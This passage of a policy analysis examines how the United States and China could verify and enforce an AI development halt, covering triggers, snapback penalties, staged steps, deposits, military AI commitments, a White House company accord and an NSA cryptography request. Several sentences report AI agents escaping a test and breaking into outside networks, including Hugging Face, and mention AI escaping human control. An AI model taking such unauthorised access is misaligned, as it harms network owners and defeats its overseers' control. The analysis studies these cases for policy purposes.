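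The trigger for stopping would have to be worded very exactly. Suppose the United States and China had agreed to stop once AI capabilities advanced at twice their earlier pace. In its October assessment, METR estimated that the pace had about doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, so one government could have declared the trigger met while the other denied it in good faith. The agreement would have to specify who measures the pace, and whether the middle or the bottom of the range must reach the threshold.

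The nuclear test moratorium shows why the end of a halt needs careful planning. Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year, and when the year was over the three governments had neither a treaty nor a rule for continuing without one. A fixed end date is easy to check, but both sides can spend the halt preparing to resume. Ending the halt when a safety condition is met, such as having a reliable way to monitor AI agents, fits its purpose better, but a government that benefits from the halt can always reject the evidence that the condition has been met. The agreement therefore also needs a rule for what happens if the parties can't agree on this.

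Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any party could complain to the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking the agreement. UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted, so Iran's friends on the Council could not veto the penalty. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites this "snapback" as a precedent for automatic penalties in AI. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. The rule stopped the two countries from vetoing the sanctions but did not make them enforce them. Enforcement would be harder still in an AI agreement if the accused were China or the United States.

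### An automatic right to resume

A great power can punish a violation without anyone's help by restarting its own programme. An automatic right to resume lets it do so as soon as an agreed event occurs, such as a finding of cheating or a ten-day refusal to admit inspectors. A cheat then can't count on months of argument before its rival responds. In Gan's example, each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement's life by about four months.

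The London naval treaty of 1930 had a similar provision, known as the "escalator clause". A member that felt threatened by a non-member's shipbuilding could exceed the treaty's limits after telling the other members, which could then build more in proportion. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States used a clause like it in a later treaty to raise the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, because Japan would not say what it was building. The clause let the three countries adjust without abandoning their treaty, but it did nothing to restrain Japan.

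A right to resume also makes a halt fragile, because inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly report a breach in 2% of months, the chance of at least one false alarm is 32% over a 19-month halt, which is about the limit in Gan's main example, and 70% over Plan A's five-year pause. Negotiators could make the response gradual, so that the accuser first gets its staff and chips ready and starts training only if the suspect site stays closed. But waiting uses up part of the response window.

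### Stopping in small steps

Rivals that don't trust each other can stop in stages. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood recommended that one Cold War superpower announce small concessions one at a time and invite the other to match them. President George H. W. Bush's nuclear cuts in 1991 took a similar approach, but were larger.

The payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma show the benefit of halting in steps. Racing alone is worth 10, a joint halt 6, a joint race 4 and halting alone 0. If these payoffs are divided equally among ten steps, a state that takes the first step while its rival does not is 0.4 worse off than in a joint race, compared with 4 if it had stopped everything at once. A state that cheats on the first step gains 0.4 but loses a total of 1.8 over the nine later steps, or 0.2 on each, if its rival stops cooperating. Cheating is worthwhile in the last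 two steps, when there is little cooperation left to lose, so the series should have no obvious end.

For frontier models, each step might close one more large data centre to training runs. For weapons, the first step might be to keep self-rewriting software out of one class of drone. But small steps protect a state only if each one carries only a small share of the danger. If a single secret training run could be decisive, a rival could match every step in public and still win through that one run.

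### Deposits that a cheat would lose

A state can also hand over something valuable that it will lose if it cheats. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests putting AI chips in a country that their owner doesn't control and letting the owner use them remotely. If the owner broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Chinese companies that rent chips abroad already run a roughly similar risk.

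The deposit would have to be large. In the same payoffs, racing alone is worth 4 more than a joint halt. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, a deposit worth F deters cheating only when qF is more than 4. If they catch half of all cheats, F must exceed 8, which is more than the joint halt itself is worth. If they catch 32%, F must exceed 12.5. Better inspection therefore reduces the deposit needed.

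### Promising not to use an advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* is mainly about how the United States could convincingly promise not to destroy other countries as independent states, even if AI gave it the power to do so. This promise differs from a halt because the United States could make it and keep racing. But fear of what the winner will do is one reason for rivals to race or attack, so a promise that reduced that fear might make a halt easier to negotiate.

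In the paper's basic model, state A may be restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. State B can start a preventive war, in which each side loses c, or it can wait. If B waits, A gains its decisive advantage, and an aggressive A values exploiting it at V. A promise will stop an aggressive A only if m, the loss A would suffer by breaking it, is at least V. If A values dominance at 100 and would lose 5 in reputation by breaking its word, B should ignore the promise.

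Spending money at the outset to show good intentions doesn't help either, because the money is gone whatever A does later. An aggressive A would gladly pay, since avoiding the war gives it the chance to dominate. Diplomats' assurances have the same weakness and cost even less.

Two further problems make promises about superintelligence especially hard to believe. A state that becomes overwhelmingly strong may no longer care about sanctions, deposits or its reputation. This is less serious for a halt, because a state that breaks a pause needs months to become that strong, and penalties can still hurt it during that time. A state's intentions may also change, because power changes people or because voters choose someone else. Ordinary treaties have this problem too. A new American president left the Iran agreement in 2018, three years after his predecessor's government negotiated it.

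Several of the paper's milder proposals would make American policy harder to change in secret. The government could appoint officials known for restraint, tell more members of Congress about secret AI weapons, and give Congress more say over a first strike. Any such law would need careful drafting. An earlier bill on war powers covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, but an AI attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours. The proposals might also persuade rivals that the United States expects to have new weapons soon, which could speed up the race.

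The strongest proposals would make aggression physically difficult. Engineers could design weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or data centres that lose power if their owner strikes first. Either side might try to fool the sensors, and a weapon can detect where it is far more reliably than whether its side has been attacked, so limits on where weapons can operate look more practical. *Demonstrating Restraint* acknowledges that these ideas are far outside current policy.

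A limit built into a self-improving AI must also survive in the successor the AI helps to design, and in every version after that. Nobody knows how to guarantee this. Such a guarantee would create another danger, because developers might be unable to correct a mistake that every later version inherited.

The case for restraint looks stronger if rivals are unsure what will happen. Suppose B rates the harm from a war at 30 and the harm from American domination at 100. B should attack only if it thinks domination is more than 30% likely. If B sees a 60% chance that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, a 70% chance that the United States would gain it first and a 50% chance that the United States would then abuse it, B would put the chance of domination at 21%. Modest reassurance could keep that estimate below the threshold. If B were certain of the first two points, its estimate would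 be 50%, and the United States would have to convince B that the chance of abuse was below 30%. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers reassurance difficult in that situation, but says a lot of policy effort combined with technical breakthroughs might achieve it.

### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary arrangement that helps rivals observe each other or share information, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It carries no penalty for cheating. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, applies the idea to two arrangements that the United States announced after Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September. One is a US-China dialogue on "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November. The other is a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan notes that neither has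 any means of enforcement or verification, or would slow AI development or change the balance between the two countries.

The channel could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. If an American company's agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a military attack. A quick message from Washington would at least give Beijing another explanation to consider. Beijing would be much more likely to believe the message if the channel already had a record of honest reports about smaller incidents.

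### What governments have accepted for military AI

Existing commitments mostly concern who makes decisions and how carefully armed forces test their systems. None requires a state to stop improving AI.

| Commitment | Does it bind? | Can rivals check it? | Would it stop or remove anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive on autonomous weapons, 2023 | Only the Pentagon, which can change it | No | Possibly a single weapon that misbehaves |
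| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | No | It asks for the ability to switch systems off |
| US-China statement on nuclear use, 2024 | No | No | No |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | No | No |
| Trump-Xi talks, November 2026 | No | No | No |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Not yet |

The Pentagon's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) comes closest to a rule about withdrawal. It requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the ethical principles it applies to AI weapons, operators must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The directive doesn't specify when they must do so, or how a force should fight without the system. It also requires testers to re-evaluate a weapon that changes through learning. This is the most relevant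 existing rule for weapons that improve themselves, because for a weapon that learned every day it would come close to a ban on learning in the field.

The directive doesn't cover cyber tools or systems that aren't weapons, so it wouldn't apply to the National Security Agency's use of Mythos to probe networks, or to a chatbot that helps planners choose targets. It is also the Pentagon's own policy, and the deputy secretary can waive its senior review of new autonomous weapons if the need is urgent. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Congress has asked only that the Pentagon report changes to the directive within 30 days.

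The United States promoted similar principles internationally in 2023 through the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Under these principles, armed forces should be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, and should monitor systems that keep learning to check that their safety features still work. The declaration is not legally binding and sets up no inspections, and China and Russia, the two countries that most worry the United States, have not endorsed it. An early version also called for human control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final version does not.

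China accepted that point separately. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Lonergan. Neither side can inspect the other's command systems, but the promise is fairly believable because few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine anyway. The promise covers only the decision to use the weapons, so AI could still assess a missile warning and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to accept or reject its assessment.

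Trump and Xi apparently went further when they met in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should be involved in military decisions made with AI, and counted this among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. In its own account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

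Even a written promise to involve people would constrain governments very little. American forces were processing about a thousand potential targets a day in Iran. At that rate, twenty officers working ten-hour shifts could spend 12 minutes on each target, and two officers could spend just over one. Both arrangements involve people, so both would satisfy the promise. Either government could also let developers improve the AI that proposes the targets as fast as they can without breaking its word.

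The UN decision could eventually lead to firmer commitments. Governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and the governments left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The text is due in late 2028, about when Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks a model will probably have trained its own successor. Rules about how a weapon selects and attacks a target wouldn't necessarily limit the models that armed forces use for planning, intelligence or cyber operations.

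### The White House accord

The most prominent American commitment of 2026 binds companies but not the armed forces. On 29 September, after that month's calls for a slowdown, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Trump called the commitment "morally binding".

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers of controls. Each company must monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. An internal team must check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator must assess it independently, and a committee of the company's board must receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes any problems.

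The first layer lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and requires that models not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (wording also given in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*). Because this covers only unintended access, an agent that breaks into Hugging Face on its own initiative violates the commitment, but a model that breaks into a foreign network on an intelligence agency's orders does not. None of the four layers mentions weapons, targeting or military customers. They also don't require a company to pause training or withdraw a model, though a board could presumably decide that doing so was the only way to fix a problem.

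The president's signature adds no duty for the Pentagon, because every layer applies to the companies. Under the first layer, a company is supposed to monitor its models in use, which may not be workable for military copies. The district court in the Anthropic case found that the company had no access to Claude once it was inside a national security system. An auditor who depended on the company's records could not see how the model was used there either.

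There is also little to hold the companies to their word. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the announcement included no means of enforcement, though the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is a reason to value the outside auditor more than the internal team, and to have the auditor report to someone who can order a company to stop.

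The accord could still help a later agreement between states. Companies that keep records for auditors could more easily show foreign inspectors what they had done. A government also needs to know what its companies are doing before it can promise a rival that they will stop. But China is not a party, so Beijing has no right to see the results even if American companies follow all four layers.

### When a security agency asks for a pause

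In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, which protects bank transfers, private messages and military communications. It also reportedly asked them to confine further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) cites the New York Times for both requests. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

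The two companies answered publicly on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. This gave the agency some of the secrecy it wanted, but the companies did not announce a pause or publicly promise to stop the research.

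The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the reported plan would serve both purposes. Fewer people would learn how to attack the encryption that Americans rely on, while the agency would stay close to whatever research continued. The request is consistent with the agency's continued use of Mythos after the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products, since it was asking the companies to stop working on their own, not asking the United States to give up the capability.

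A Chinese official would have little reason to see this as restraint. The Soviets wrongly suspected after 1969 that American work on germ weapons had continued in secret, and the reported request openly allows a small team to continue. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects for a different reason in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If Chinese researchers found the same weaknesses while American ones were pausing, the United States would have less time to replace its encryption.

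Cryptography is also an unusually easy case for a security agency. A weakness in widely used encryption exposes the agency's own country along with its enemies, the research field is narrow, and the agency would not have to give up any tool it already used. AI that escaped human control would also threaten its owner as much as anyone else. But the NSA would have to forgo the next Mythos under a pause in frontier models, and give up the one it has under a withdrawal.
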